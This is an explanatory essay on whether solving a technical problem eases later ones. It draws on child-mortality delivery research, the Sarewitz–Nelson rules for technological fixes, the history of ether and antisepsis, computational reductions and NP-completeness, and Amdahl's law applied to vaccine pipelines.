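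On this method, full delivery would have prevented 6.0 million deaths, or 63%. Counting only the measures with strong evidence behind them, the figure was 5.5 million, or 57%. These are some of the individual estimates:

| Measure | Coverage | Deaths prevented if this measure alone reached full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Oral rehydration therapy (a drink of salts and sugar for diarrhoea) | 20% | 1,477,000 |
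| Bed nets and other materials treated with insecticide | 2% | 691,000 |
| Antibiotics for pneumonia | 40% | 577,000 |
| Hib vaccine (against a cause of pneumonia) | 1% | 403,000 |
| Measles vaccine | 68% | 103,000 |

Measles vaccine is at the bottom because health workers were already giving it to most children, so there was less left to gain. Coverage of the Hib vaccine and treated nets was low because both were fairly new. Health services had had longer to deliver oral rehydration, but it was still reaching only one case in five.

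The estimate is conservative in omitting some measures, such as longer gaps between births, which appeared to reduce child deaths by 19% in India. It is optimistic in assuming 99% coverage, which no health service in a very poor country was close to achieving for most of these measures. Jones and colleagues calculated the most that delivery could achieve, but did not work out the cost or predict that anybody would manage it.

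They concluded that there was "no need to wait for new vaccines, new drugs, or new technology", although research should continue. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's press release, *Child deaths target could be achieved easily, but time is running out* (2003), made a bolder claim. The target was the United Nations goal of reducing child mortality by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015, and the release described treatments "costing just a few pence". This is the "once solved" argument again, from people who wanted the money to go to delivery. A few pence pays for a packet of salts, but not for the health worker who brings it to the village or teaches a mother to use it. Bryce, Black and colleagues later devoted a separate study, *Can the world afford to save the lives of 6 million children*, to the cost of delivering the 23 measures. The world missed the 2015 target, cutting the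 death rate by about half.

New tools mattered too, because even full delivery of all 23 measures would have left 3.6 million deaths a year, including most of those from oxygen shortage at birth. Jones and colleagues left out vaccines against rotavirus and pneumococcus, major causes of diarrhoea and pneumonia, because researchers were still assessing them. Many poor countries have since adopted both. A donor who stopped funding vaccine research in 2003 because there was "no need to wait" would have made a serious mistake.

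Jones and colleagues suspected that money and attention were going to the wrong things, but they had no figures on spending. Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007) provided some in *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact*. They sorted research grants on child mortality into those for creating or improving technologies and those for getting technologies delivered and used, and found that 97% were for new technologies. *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* reports that the grants came from the two largest non-commercial funders, the National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation. The new technologies could reduce child mortality by 22%, about a third of the reduction possible with full use of existing ones.

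The imbalance is enormous. The 97% figure makes it likely that delivery research was short of money, and that some of the first additional grants would have been unusually productive. It doesn't establish that moving a grant from vaccines to delivery would save three times as many lives, because research on delivery doesn't deliver anything by itself. Somebody still has to hire the health workers, and the money for that comes mostly from health budgets, which a count of research grants leaves out.

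Experts who ranked possible research projects reached a similar view. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked panels to set research priorities for five major causes of child death. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, written by the consultant who coordinated the work, reports that research on health policy and health systems ranked highest. The consultant did not find this surprising, given how urgent the problem was. The deadline was 2015, so a study of how to get antibiotics to village clinics could help in time, while a new vaccine probably could not. In the South African exercise, the technical experts ranked developing an HIV vaccine only 37th. A panel planning for 2040 might well have ranked the projects differently.

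Child deaths have fallen a long way since then, but the delivery argument still applies. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024 and says that proven, low-cost measures and good health care could have prevented most of these deaths. The total has more than halved since 2000, but the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. UNICEF's *Levels and trends in child mortality* says that the tools to end these deaths already exist and that countries must use them far more widely.

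UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) projects another 27.3 million child deaths before 2030 on current trends. If every country met the United Nations target for that year, 8.2 million of these children would live. If every country had the death rate of rich countries, 17.4 million would. That is 64% of the projected deaths, almost the same share as Jones and colleagues calculated. The match is partly a coincidence, because rich countries have hospitals, clean water and higher incomes as well as the low-cost measures on the 2003 list. Still, most of these children would probably survive with existing medical knowledge if they were born in a rich country.

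### Who gets the new technology

The total number of lives saved does not show which children are saved. Jones and colleagues noted that poor children are far less likely than others to receive the measures on their list. Poor children are also more likely to die, so the children who miss out are often the ones with the most to gain. A calculation that assumes equal risks will therefore tend to undervalue reaching them.

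Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, proposed a "law" that new technology introduced into an unequal society will tend to benefit the rich and powerful disproportionately. They argue that this is partly because companies, which pay for a growing share of research, develop products for people who can afford them. The people who decide how to spend public research money are also mostly well off. They cite a 1999 estimate that less than 10% of the world's health research dealt with problems responsible for over 90% of the global burden of disease. Once a new product exists, people with money, education and a good doctor tend to get it first.

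Suppose 1,000 rich people and 1,000 poor people would die of a disease without treatment. A drug prevents 20% of deaths and reaches 90% of the rich but 40% of the poor, so it saves 180 rich people and 80 poor people. A new drug that prevents 25% of deaths, with the same coverage, saves 225 and 100. The new drug helps the poor, but it helps the rich more, so the gap grows from 100 lives to 125. Giving the old drug to everybody saves 200 people in each group, which closes the gap and saves more people in total than the new drug does.

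The "law" can easily obscure the fact that the poor in this example are better off with the new drug than without it. Woodhouse and Sarewitz point out that the difference in death rates between rich and poor Americans widened between 1960 and 1986, while the government was investing heavily in medical research. Overall death rates fell in the same period. Somebody who cares only about how the poor are doing would want to know how much the death rate among the poor fell and whether other spending would have reduced it more, and the size of the gap doesn't show either.

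Woodhouse and Sarewitz looked for exceptions to their own rule. They expected cheaper products to be the main exception but decided the case was weak. Agricultural research made food cheaper, for instance, but many of the world's poorest people are farmers, and lower crop prices cut their incomes. Research on diseases of the poor seemed more promising, as did research that leads to public goods, which governments pay for and everybody can use. They relied on selected examples and did not test the "law" on a representative sample of technologies, so it is better to treat it as a warning than as a law.

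The warning applies especially to promises made on behalf of the poor. Woodhouse and Sarewitz mention enthusiasts who expected nanotechnology to give the world clean water through very fine filters, when ordinary wells and pumps could probably have solved many of the same problems sooner and for less. In 2004, supporters of stem cell research spent $24 million to persuade Californians to borrow $3 billion for it, and predicted rapid cures for diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. Woodhouse and Sarewitz thought an honest campaign would have told voters that most of the cures would not arrive for a decade or two, and that by then rising medical costs might keep many Californians from getting any new treatment.

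Even so, they name childhood vaccines as a technological fix that makes societies more equal. Much of that effect comes from how vaccines are delivered. In most countries, governments or donors buy them and health workers offer them to every child, whether or not the parents can pay. If families had to buy vaccines privately, as many patients once had to buy statins, the vaccines would go mainly to rich families' children.

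## The view that it depends on the kind of problem

Childhood vaccines are also the main example in Sarewitz and Nelson's 2008 article "Three Rules for Technological Fixes". They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, a narrower version of the contrast between medicine and schools that Nelson drew elsewhere. Researchers have studied both for generations, but only vaccination has advanced so much. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted to know why, so that governments could judge in advance which social problems a technology might largely solve.

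They proposed three rules, which Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, quotes in full:

1. Embodiment: the technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
2. Measurement: people must be able to assess its effects by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Technical core: research is most likely to be decisive when it "focuses on improving a standardized technical core that already exists".

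Sarewitz thought that technologies that meet all three can better overcome political and organisational obstacles. If so, solving the technical problem makes the later problems easier, but only for some technologies.

### Vaccines and reading lessons

A vaccine works about as well in a bad clinic as in a good one, because nearly everything that prevents the disease is in the syringe. The nurse doesn't need to understand immunity, and the child doesn't need to pay attention. Sarewitz and Nelson noted that vaccination succeeds even in America's "notoriously dysfunctional health care system", a remark quoted in *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008), a press release about the article.

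How well a reading lesson works depends on many things a textbook can't provide, such as the teacher's skill, the size of the class and whether anybody reads to the child at home. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote that no method of teaching reading had stayed dominant for long, and that compelling evidence of improvement was lacking "even over timescales of a century". This is probably too harsh, since many reading researchers think the evidence clearly favours phonics (teaching children to sound out words) over encouraging them to guess words from the context. But a school that adopts phonics still has to train its teachers, and the results depend on how well they teach it.

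A ministry could try to get round this by scripting every lesson. But according to the lecture slides *The uneven evolution of human know-how*, tight routines often make people worse at work like teaching, which takes skill and dedication.

Success is also easier to recognise in vaccination than in teaching reading. Researchers can count how many children in a vaccine trial fall ill, whereas teachers can argue for years about whether a child who pronounces every word but cannot retell the story is able to read. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that a clear benefit lets doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers work together even if they agree on little else.

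Vaccine researchers also had an existing method to improve. The first vaccine, more than two centuries ago, came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and later researchers kept the basic method and made it safer and more effective. *Vaccine Innovation, Translational Research and the Management of Knowledge Accumulation* (2012) reports that in the search for a polio vaccine, experiments on animals helped researchers combine scattered findings and move in steps from the laboratory to patients. Researchers who study reading have no animal they can use in this way.

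Sarewitz later drew a similar contrast between vaccines and face masks in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). How well a mask works depends on its material, how people wear it and how close together they stand, and he thought a century of research had not made the answer much more certain. He called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". This warning is useful because people who say that the rest will be easy once the technical problem is solved often have a vaccine in mind, which is close to the most favourable example there is.

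People can still make progress without such a technology. Sarewitz mentioned nurses who moved IV pumps out of COVID patients' rooms into the corridor so that they could watch more patients and spend less time near the virus. For problems that don't meet the rules, he wanted governments to keep funding research but describe it honestly as a long-term search with a significant chance of failure.

### Turning the rules into scores

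Few technologies simply pass or fail. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (2016), therefore turned the rules into a screening procedure. Experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. The person with the money converts each score *p* into a level of confidence, *g*(*p*), combines the three levels, and funds every technology whose result reaches a chosen threshold. For a cautious funder, Almudi and colleagues suggest

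*g*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³,

which stays low while the evidence is weak and rises quickly once it becomes fairly good. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.104, 0.5 and 0.896. If the three rules have equal weight, the overall result is

*F* = [*g*(*p*₁) × *g*(*p*₂) × *g*(*p*₃)]^(1/3).

Almudi and colleagues tried the method on dyes. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, dye-makers extracted colours from plants, insects and minerals, and the results varied with the place and the worker. Chemists then worked out which molecules produced the colours and learned to make them in a laboratory. Almudi and colleagues gave synthetic dyes 0.8 on every rule, for a result of 0.90. They gave natural dyes 0.2 for embodiment, 0.2 for their technical core and 0.5 for measurement, for a result of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, a funder would have backed only the synthetic dyes, which did win. But Almudi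 and colleagues chose the scores themselves and knew which dyes had won, so the example only illustrates the method.

Because the scores are multiplied, a technology that scores 1, 1 and 0 gets zero, although its average would be 0.67. Complete failure on one rule therefore disqualifies it. This is hard to reconcile with Almudi and colleagues' conclusion that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory to guide him and no standard design to improve. Almudi and colleagues recommend that funders back several technologies at once, which partly allows for such surprises, but a funder who used the formula to choose those technologies would still have rejected Volta's.

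They also scored five ways of storing electricity on a large scale, for the cautious funder and for an eager one whose confidence rises at the first signs of promise:

| Technology | Cautious funder | Eager funder |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Pumping water uphill | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Flywheels | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Compressed air | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Superconducting magnets | 0.10 | 0.29 |

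With the same threshold of 0.5, the cautious funder narrowly backs batteries, and the eager one also backs pumped water. Almudi and colleagues doubted that any of the five technologies would solve the problem within a reasonable time, and they thought batteries big enough to do it alone were physically unfeasible. Batteries have since become so cheap that developers routinely build them next to solar plants. The procedure ranked the right technology first, but the forecast was much too pessimistic because the scores were based on the assumption that batteries had to become enormous, when grid operators could install many ordinary ones.

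The procedure lets two officials who reach different decisions check whether they disagree about the technology or only about how cautious to be. But its results are no more accurate than the experts' scores.

### Ether and carbolic acid

Sarewitz and Nelson mostly asked where research would produce results. In *Slow Ideas*, the surgeon Gawande (2013) asked why people adopt some finished inventions within months and others only after decades.

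On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while a surgeon cut a tumour out of the man's jaw. A report appeared in November. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world were using it by June. Joseph Lister, a British surgeon, published his method of killing germs in wounds with carbolic acid in 1867, when infection killed as many as half of the patients who had major operations. Twenty years later, surgeons at the same Boston hospital still washed their hands with little care and operated in coats stiff with old blood.

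Gawande settles on two explanations. Surgeons could see and hear pain, and could see at once that ether had stopped it, while germs were invisible and infection appeared long after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's own work easier because the patient lay still, while carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. Gawande rejects explanations based on money, plausibility and difficulty. A lower death rate would have attracted paying patients, as painless surgery did, and a gas that abolished pain sounded as far-fetched as germs. Ether was fiddly to use, like Lister's method, and the wrong dose of chloroform, which many surgeons used instead, could kill.

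He saw the same pattern in a freezing hospital in northern India. Holding small or premature babies against their mothers' bare skin cuts deaths among them by a third and costs nothing. A nurse there had learned this in a class and offered it to a new mother, who said she was too cold. The nurse wrapped the baby separately and thought no more about it. A slightly chilled baby looks healthy, and by the time it falls ill the family has gone home.

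Historians mostly confirm the story about ether, although ether spread more slowly in the United States than in Europe. American medical journals ignored it for several weeks, and the first Philadelphia operation with ether listed in *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* took place in July 1847. Ether also changed surgery less than people often suppose. According to *Honour and subsistence*, the historian Martin Pernick found that American surgeons did not operate on many more patients than before, except among the most gravely ill.

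The story about antisepsis needs more correction. Gawande describes strikingly lower rates of infection and death, which surgeons then largely ignored, but Tröhler shows in *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system* that the evidence was much weaker. Lister's first paper described eleven patients with broken bones that had pierced the skin. In 1870 he reported that 16 of 35 amputation patients had died before he introduced his method and 6 of 40 afterwards, so the death rate fell from 46% to 15%.

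Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. A worse problem with the comparison was that death rates at Lister's hospital in Glasgow rose and fell with epidemics. Among patients who lost an arm, the rate for the whole hospital was 50% in one year of the early 1860s and 12% the next. It was only 9% in 1865, a year for which Lister gave no figures because, he wrote, the records were "unfortunately imperfect". Tröhler suspects this was a pretext. When colleagues asked for better statistics, Lister refused and relied on individual cases and laboratory results, according to McGill University's *No time for statistics*. The surgeon Lawson Tait, who used strict cleanliness but no carbolic acid, reported only three deaths in a hundred operations to remove ovaries. *The Lancet* repeatedly suggested trying antisepsis in one hospital ward and making a proper comparison,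 but apparently nobody did.

Lister's critics therefore had "very good reasons", as Worboys (2013) puts it in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*. Worboys also emphasises how much the method depended on the surgeon. Lister published many pages of instructions on how to mix the putty for a dressing, where to hold the rag and when to change it, and he kept revising them. Many surgeons adopted some parts and left out others. When their patients died, Lister's supporters blamed careless work and his opponents blamed the method, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

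Gawande's two differences also can't explain why surgeons in some countries were keener than others, because germs were invisible and carbolic acid burned surgeons' hands in every country. According to Cross's *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol*, around 1875 German surgeons were enthusiastic about the method, French surgeons were lukewarm, and few English surgeons applied it thoroughly. Tröhler suggests that German surgeons found it easier to accept ideas from the laboratory.

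Gawande's explanation is probably still partly right, but the three rules help complete it. Antisepsis in the 1870s depended on the user's skill, and surgeons could not agree on how to measure its success. In both respects it was more like a reading lesson than a vaccine. Surgeons later began to sterilise their instruments with heat, using sterilisers that worked equally well for a careless surgeon.

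Slow adoption is also not always a failure. *The spread of medical innovations*, a Cognition and Culture reply to Gawande, cites a review of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal, many of which suggested that current practices were ineffective. Doctors who had been slow to adopt those practices had spared their patients from them. Even Lister eventually gave up the carbolic spray that surgeons had strongly disliked.

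### Questions to ask of a breakthrough

The three rules and the history of surgery suggest some questions to ask about any new technology:

1. How much does the result depend on the skill and care of the people who use it?
2. Would people who disagree about other things agree on whether it worked?
3. Do researchers already have a standard version to improve?
4. Can the users see the problem, and see soon afterwards that it has gone?
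5. Do the users themselves gain, or do they bear the cost while other people gain?

Sarewitz and Nelson applied their own rules to climate change. Hill reports that they concluded that research should concentrate on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air rather than on clean energy.

They had good reasons to like the idea. The machine captures carbon dioxide without requiring billions of people to change their habits, and it does as much good in a desert as in a city. Engineers can measure how much it captures, and they can improve on existing equipment, since submarines have long removed carbon dioxide from the air their crews breathe. However, outdoor air contains much less carbon dioxide, and companies are still trying quite different designs.

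The answers are much worse for the people who would have to buy carbon removal machines. Nobody can see or feel the effect of removing a tonne of carbon dioxide. As with carbon capture at a power station, the owner pays while almost all the benefit goes to others. In the early 2020s the largest plant removed about 4,000 tonnes a year, which the world emits in less than four seconds, and customers paid about $1,500 per tonne.

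Solar power became cheap and spread quickly in the same years. Air capture has had far less money, so nobody knows how cheap it could have become with equal funding. But a government that had moved its research money from clean energy to air capture in 2008 would probably regret it.

The mistake may not lie in the rules, since a solar panel does well on all three. It turns sunlight into electricity whoever owns it, its price per watt is easy to measure, and engineers had been improving silicon cells for decades. Sarewitz and Nelson were presumably thinking of the whole task of replacing the world's power stations, cars and furnaces, which looks much less promising. The answer therefore depends on whether the rules are applied to the device or to everything that has to change around it, and the rules don't specify which.

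### When people refuse

In *The Vaccine Exception*, written as the first people were getting COVID-19 vaccines, Sarewitz described vaccines as so special that the technology "even trumps politics". He pointed to politicians who had encouraged doubts about the disease and were now getting vaccinated early. Within a year, millions of American adults had turned down a free vaccine, Republicans much more often than Democrats.

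A defender of the rules could answer that the COVID vaccines did not fully meet them. Sarewitz expected vaccines to give immunity for years or decades, but protection against infection faded within months. Vaccinated people caught the disease, so critics could say the vaccines didn't work, even though they still prevented many deaths.

The same defence can't be made for the measles vaccine. Measles killed more than 2.6 million people in 1963 and 95,000 in 2017, according to Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, and the vaccine protects most people for life. Some parents still refuse it, and if one family in twenty does, measles can spread again. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles infects about fifteen others, so outbreaks die out only if more than 1 − 1/15, or 93%, of people are immune. Two doses protect about 97% of those who get them, so about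 96% of children need both.

Sarewitz and Nelson knew that people had opposed vaccines from the beginning. They thought this opposition had not stopped the long-term advance of vaccines, partly because people kept improving them in ways that addressed objections about safety and effectiveness. That may be true over two centuries, but long-term progress doesn't help much during an outbreak, and some objections have nothing to do with the quality of the vaccine.

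Pielke suggests that the success of vaccination makes the case for it less persuasive. In a single year in the early 1950s, polio struck almost 58,000 Americans and killed more than 3,000. By 2000 the country had no cases, and most parents had never met anyone with the disease. When parents feared polio every summer, the vaccine had the same advantage as ether, because it removed something terrible that everybody could see. Now it is more like carbolic acid, because the disease is invisible and the parent sees a crying child with a sore arm. Pielke thinks persuading such parents may depend more on their trust in public health officials than on any effect they can observe.

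The rules also leave out who benefits, which worried Woodhouse and Sarewitz, and whether people want the problem solved this way at all. Pielke quotes Sarewitz and Nelson as saying that a successful fix lets people keep "the diversity of values and interests" that block other solutions. This works as long as people don't object to the technology itself. For example, some people see contraception as a solution to unwanted pregnancy, but others think it encourages immoral behaviour. A more reliable contraceptive will not persuade the second group and may well alarm them more.

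## Does difficulty carry over from one problem to the next?

Someone who can do a hard task can often do an easier one of the same kind, as a pianist who can play Liszt can usually play a hymn. Part of the appeal of the "once solved" argument seems to come from extending this inference to problems of quite different kinds, such as assuming that if scientists can find a vaccine, someone can surely deliver it to a village. Theoretical computer scientists have made the inference precise, and it is valid in their field, but it depends on a link between problems that finding a vaccine and delivering it don't have.

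### Where the inference works

Suppose a host has six guests and wants to know whether any four of them all know one another. Eve has never met Ann, Carl or Fred, and Fred has never met Ben or Dina. All the other pairs know each other.

The host has no method for this, but has a program for placing museum guards. Each guard stands in a room and can see every corridor that leads from it. Given a floor plan and a number of guards, the program works out whether they can watch all the corridors. So the host draws an imaginary museum, with one room for each guest and a corridor between the rooms of any two strangers, and asks whether two guards are enough.

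Two guards can watch every corridor if they stand in Eve's and Fred's rooms. No corridor joins two of the other four rooms, so Ann, Ben, Carl and Dina all know one another. Conversely, if four guests all know one another, every corridor has an end in one of the other two rooms, where a guard can see it. In general, a party of *n* guests includes *k* who all know one another exactly when *n* − *k* guards can watch the museum.

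A translation like this is called a reduction. *Polynomial-Time Reductions* (Wayne, 2001), a set of Princeton lecture slides, proves the same result under the names "clique" and "vertex cover". Because the party problem reduces to the guard problem, a fast program for guards also gives us a fast program for parties. This is all computer scientists mean when they say the guard problem is "at least as hard as" the party problem. "Fast" roughly means that the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of guests, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every group is not fast, since 100 people can form about 10²⁹ groups of 50.

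The direction of a reduction matters. Anyone who can find the factors of a number can tell whether it is prime, so testing for primes reduces to factoring. Wayne notes that experts generally did not believe that factoring reduces to testing for primes. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a fast test for primes that is always right, but it did not help people factor large numbers. RSA encryption relies on this difference in difficulty, because its users need to find large primes easily while eavesdroppers must be unable to factor the products of those primes.

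In some cases, a huge number of problems reduce to a single one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in a moment. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it.

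A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012) recounts that Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently introduced NP-completeness in 1971, and that Richard Karp showed how widely it applied a year later. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, including finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

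For these problems the "once solved" argument is correct. P versus NP is the question of whether a fast method exists, and it is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls a joke from that time that anyone who proved that P equals NP would win all seven million, because they could use the method to find the other six proofs.

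P versus NP is still open, but something similar happened on a smaller scale in October 2026. Researchers had spent years proving that many problems reduce to one about finding triangles in networks, which they took as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Then Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a faster method for a version of it. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) explain how the existing reductions turned this into faster methods for a range of problems, including 3SUM (deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero) and finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. Of seven well-known problems they list, five became faster to solve at once. The other two did not, because nobody had a reduction from them to the triangle problem.

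Even in mathematics, a solution can have little practical use. The new method cuts the number of steps for 3SUM from about *n*² to about *n*^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 1% of the work, and the method's overhead probably adds more than that. Fortnow expects that another record-breaking method from the same month, for a standard logic problem, will never beat the programs people already use. A proof that P equals NP might likewise come with a method too slow to ever run.

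### Harder, but in a different sense

Vaccine delivery would reduce to vaccine discovery only if someone could translate questions about delivery into questions about discovery. Delivery questions include how a clinic without electricity can keep doses frozen, and how a nurse can win over parents who remember a campaign that made children ill. Nobody can restate these as questions about which molecule produces immunity and then use the answer to keep the doses frozen or persuade the parents.

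When people say that discovery is harder than delivery, they mean that it takes more time, talent or money. They may be right, but delivery could still be hard, and completing the discovery doesn't necessarily make it easier. Outside mathematics, the closest thing to a reduction would be a solution that could itself do the later work, which is what some people hope for from AI.

A weaker version of the inference is that an organisation which has done something very difficult must be competent, so it will probably cope with what comes next. Its past success is reasonable evidence of this when the same people do both jobs and the jobs need similar skills. But the team that develops a vaccine usually hands it to a health ministry, and the team's success is little evidence of the ministry's competence.

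People's sense of what is hard is also less reliable than they tend to think. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours, so that no neighbouring countries match, is NP-complete. The same question about four colours is trivial, because every map can be coloured with four, but most people would guess that it is at least as hard. Wayne comments on this example that we shouldn't always believe our intuition.

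Experts make such mistakes too. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a draft that Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier. The draft described the widespread belief that nobody could improve substantially on the usual method for 3SUM, and gave as one reason that many people had tried and failed. Gasarch cautioned that this was not mathematical evidence, and the belief turned out to be false. Someone who judges finding a vaccine to be harder than delivering it because many scientists have failed to find one is relying on the same kind of evidence, which is worth something but is not enough to base a thirty-year plan on.

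### How the steps combine

Suppose a vaccine already exists, and five things must go right before a child is protected. The local government has to buy the vaccine, a lorry has to bring it to the clinic, the refrigerator has to work, the parents have to bring the child, and the child has to come back for the remaining doses. If each step succeeds for 80% of the children who got through the one before, the share who get through all five is

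0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

An official in charge of any one of these steps could fairly call it a success, but two-thirds of the children are still unprotected. Perfecting a single step raises the share of children protected to only 41%. Raising all five steps from 80% to 84% does slightly better, at 42%, and may well be easier, since the last few children are usually the hardest to reach. Protecting 80% of children would require each step to succeed nearly 96% of the time.

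A bottleneck is the step that currently limits the result. If one of the five steps succeeds for only 20% of children, the total falls to 8%. Doubling that step to 40% doubles the total, while raising one of the others to 100% increases it by only a quarter. The vaccine's efficacy is another factor in this multiplication, as it was in the break-even formula.

The 33% depends on how officials measure each step. If they measure every step against all children, and the same 20% miss out each time, 80% get through. The losses probably overlap a good deal, because a village without a road often has no refrigerator or nurse either. So more children get through than the multiplication suggests, but fixing only one step may do nothing for these villages.

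When steps happen one after another, their times add up. Suppose a vaccine takes 10 years to discover, 8 to test in trials and 12 to distribute, for a total of 30. If discovery became instant, the vaccine would still take 20 years to reach everyone, so the whole process would be only 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 times as fast.

The general rule is Amdahl's law. Let *T* be the total time, *p* the share of it that one step takes, and *s* the number of times faster that step becomes. The other steps still take (1 − *p*)*T*, and the improved one takes *pT* ÷ *s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

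speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*].

As *s* grows without limit, *p* ÷ *s* shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Discovery takes a third of the time, so the limit is 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. These are some of the alternatives:

| Change | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery twice as fast | 25 | 1.2 |
| Distribution twice as fast | 24 | 1.25 |
| Discovery instant | 20 | 1.5 |
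| Every step twice as fast | 15 | 2 |

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, whose original paper (1967) contains no equations. At the time, some engineers wanted to build computers out of many processors working side by side. Amdahl pointed out that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so even if everything else took no time, computers would run only five to seven times as fast. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing "is wasted" unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

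Many-processor machines still succeeded, partly because people who get a faster computer often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. John Gustafson made this point in 1988 as a counterpoint to Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites it and applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI.

This is also a good reply in defense of vaccine research. Suppose a country needs five vaccines and its laboratories can search for only one at a time. They find the last one after 50 years, and it reaches everybody after 70. If discovery were instant, the five trials could run at the same time and the same nurses could deliver all five vaccines, so everybody would have them after 20 years. The process is now 3.5 times faster, because discovery took 50 of the 70 years. The gain would be smaller if the trials competed for volunteers or the nurses were already overworked.

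The vaccine calculation also assumes that each step begins when the previous one ends and takes a fixed time. Doing five years of the distribution work, such as training nurses, during the trials would save the country as much time as making discovery twice as fast. And if researchers find a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, distribution may take 6 years instead of 12. Discovering such a vaccine instantly would cut the total to 14 years, making the whole process 2.1 times as fast.

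Whether a slow step holds everything up also depends on what can replace it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point about shortages of labour, data and computing power in AI research. A vaccine that needs one dose instead of three lets the same nurses protect up to three times as many people, so better technology can make up for a shortage of nurses, but not for a ministry that refuses to approve the vaccine. Economists disagree about how much such obstacles matter for growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several models in which hard-to-improve research steps hold back the rest, and one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode anyway if automation advances fast enough.

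### What a solution can do to the next step

A solution can solve the next problem, ease it, leave it alone or make it worse.

Proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim in computer science, also solved the problems that came next. Researchers had spent years showing that if the conjecture was true, no fast method could even approximate the answers to certain other problems slightly better than a standard method does, unless P equals NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. The proof immediately turned all those conditional results into theorems, but only because other people had already done the work of deriving them from the conjecture.

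The breathalyser made it easier to prove in court that a driver was drunk. Before it existed, police officers often had to rely on how the driver walked and talked. The device gave them a number, which was much harder to dispute. It was still up to parliaments to set a legal limit and officers to stop cars.

Many solutions do not make the next problem easier. The Unique Games proof was one of 372 solutions to open problems that OpenAI released that day. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow called the work incredibly impressive but said that none of it brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

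A practical method for solving NP-complete problems would make computer security much worse, because anyone who had it could break the codes that protect bank payments and private messages. Fortnow considers this worry short-term thinking, since the same method would help people cure diseases. Gasarch replied in a comment under the *Computational Complexity* post that civilisation would first have to get through the period when the codes were broken, and doubted that it would come through well. Fortnow may be right about the benefits, but banks would have to replace their codes before most of the cures arrived.

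A solution can also create new conflicts. Once a vaccine exists, countries may outbid one another for the first doses, and its owner has a patent to defend. The same solution can ease one later problem and worsen another. Cheap solar panels, for example, reduced the need for climate treaties but overloaded the grid at midday. So each remaining problem has to be judged easy or hard separately.

### When success attracts help

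Someone who favours technology first can object that the chain calculations treat money and political will as fixed. If a parliament that refused to pay for a hypothetical vaccine will pay for a real one, discovery speeds up distribution, even though neither problem reduces to the other.

A simple model shows when to expect this. Let *K* be what delivery would cost a funder, *B* the value the funder places on the benefits if the treatment works, and *p* the probability, in the funder's opinion, that it does. Before the trial, the funder is willing to pay for delivery only if *pB* is greater than *K*. A successful trial raises *p* to nearly 1, so the funder then pays if *B* is greater than *K*. The trial therefore changes the decision only when

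*pB* < *K* < *B*.

Suppose a minister values a vaccine's benefits at $500 million, thinks it has a 10% chance of working, and would have to spend $100 million on delivery. Before the trial, the expected benefit is only $50 million, so the minister refuses to pay. After a successful trial, it is nearly $500 million, and the minister pays. But if delivery costs $600 million, the minister refuses both times. The minister also refuses both times if delivery still costs $100 million but the minister values the benefits at only $80 million because most of them go to people without votes or influence.

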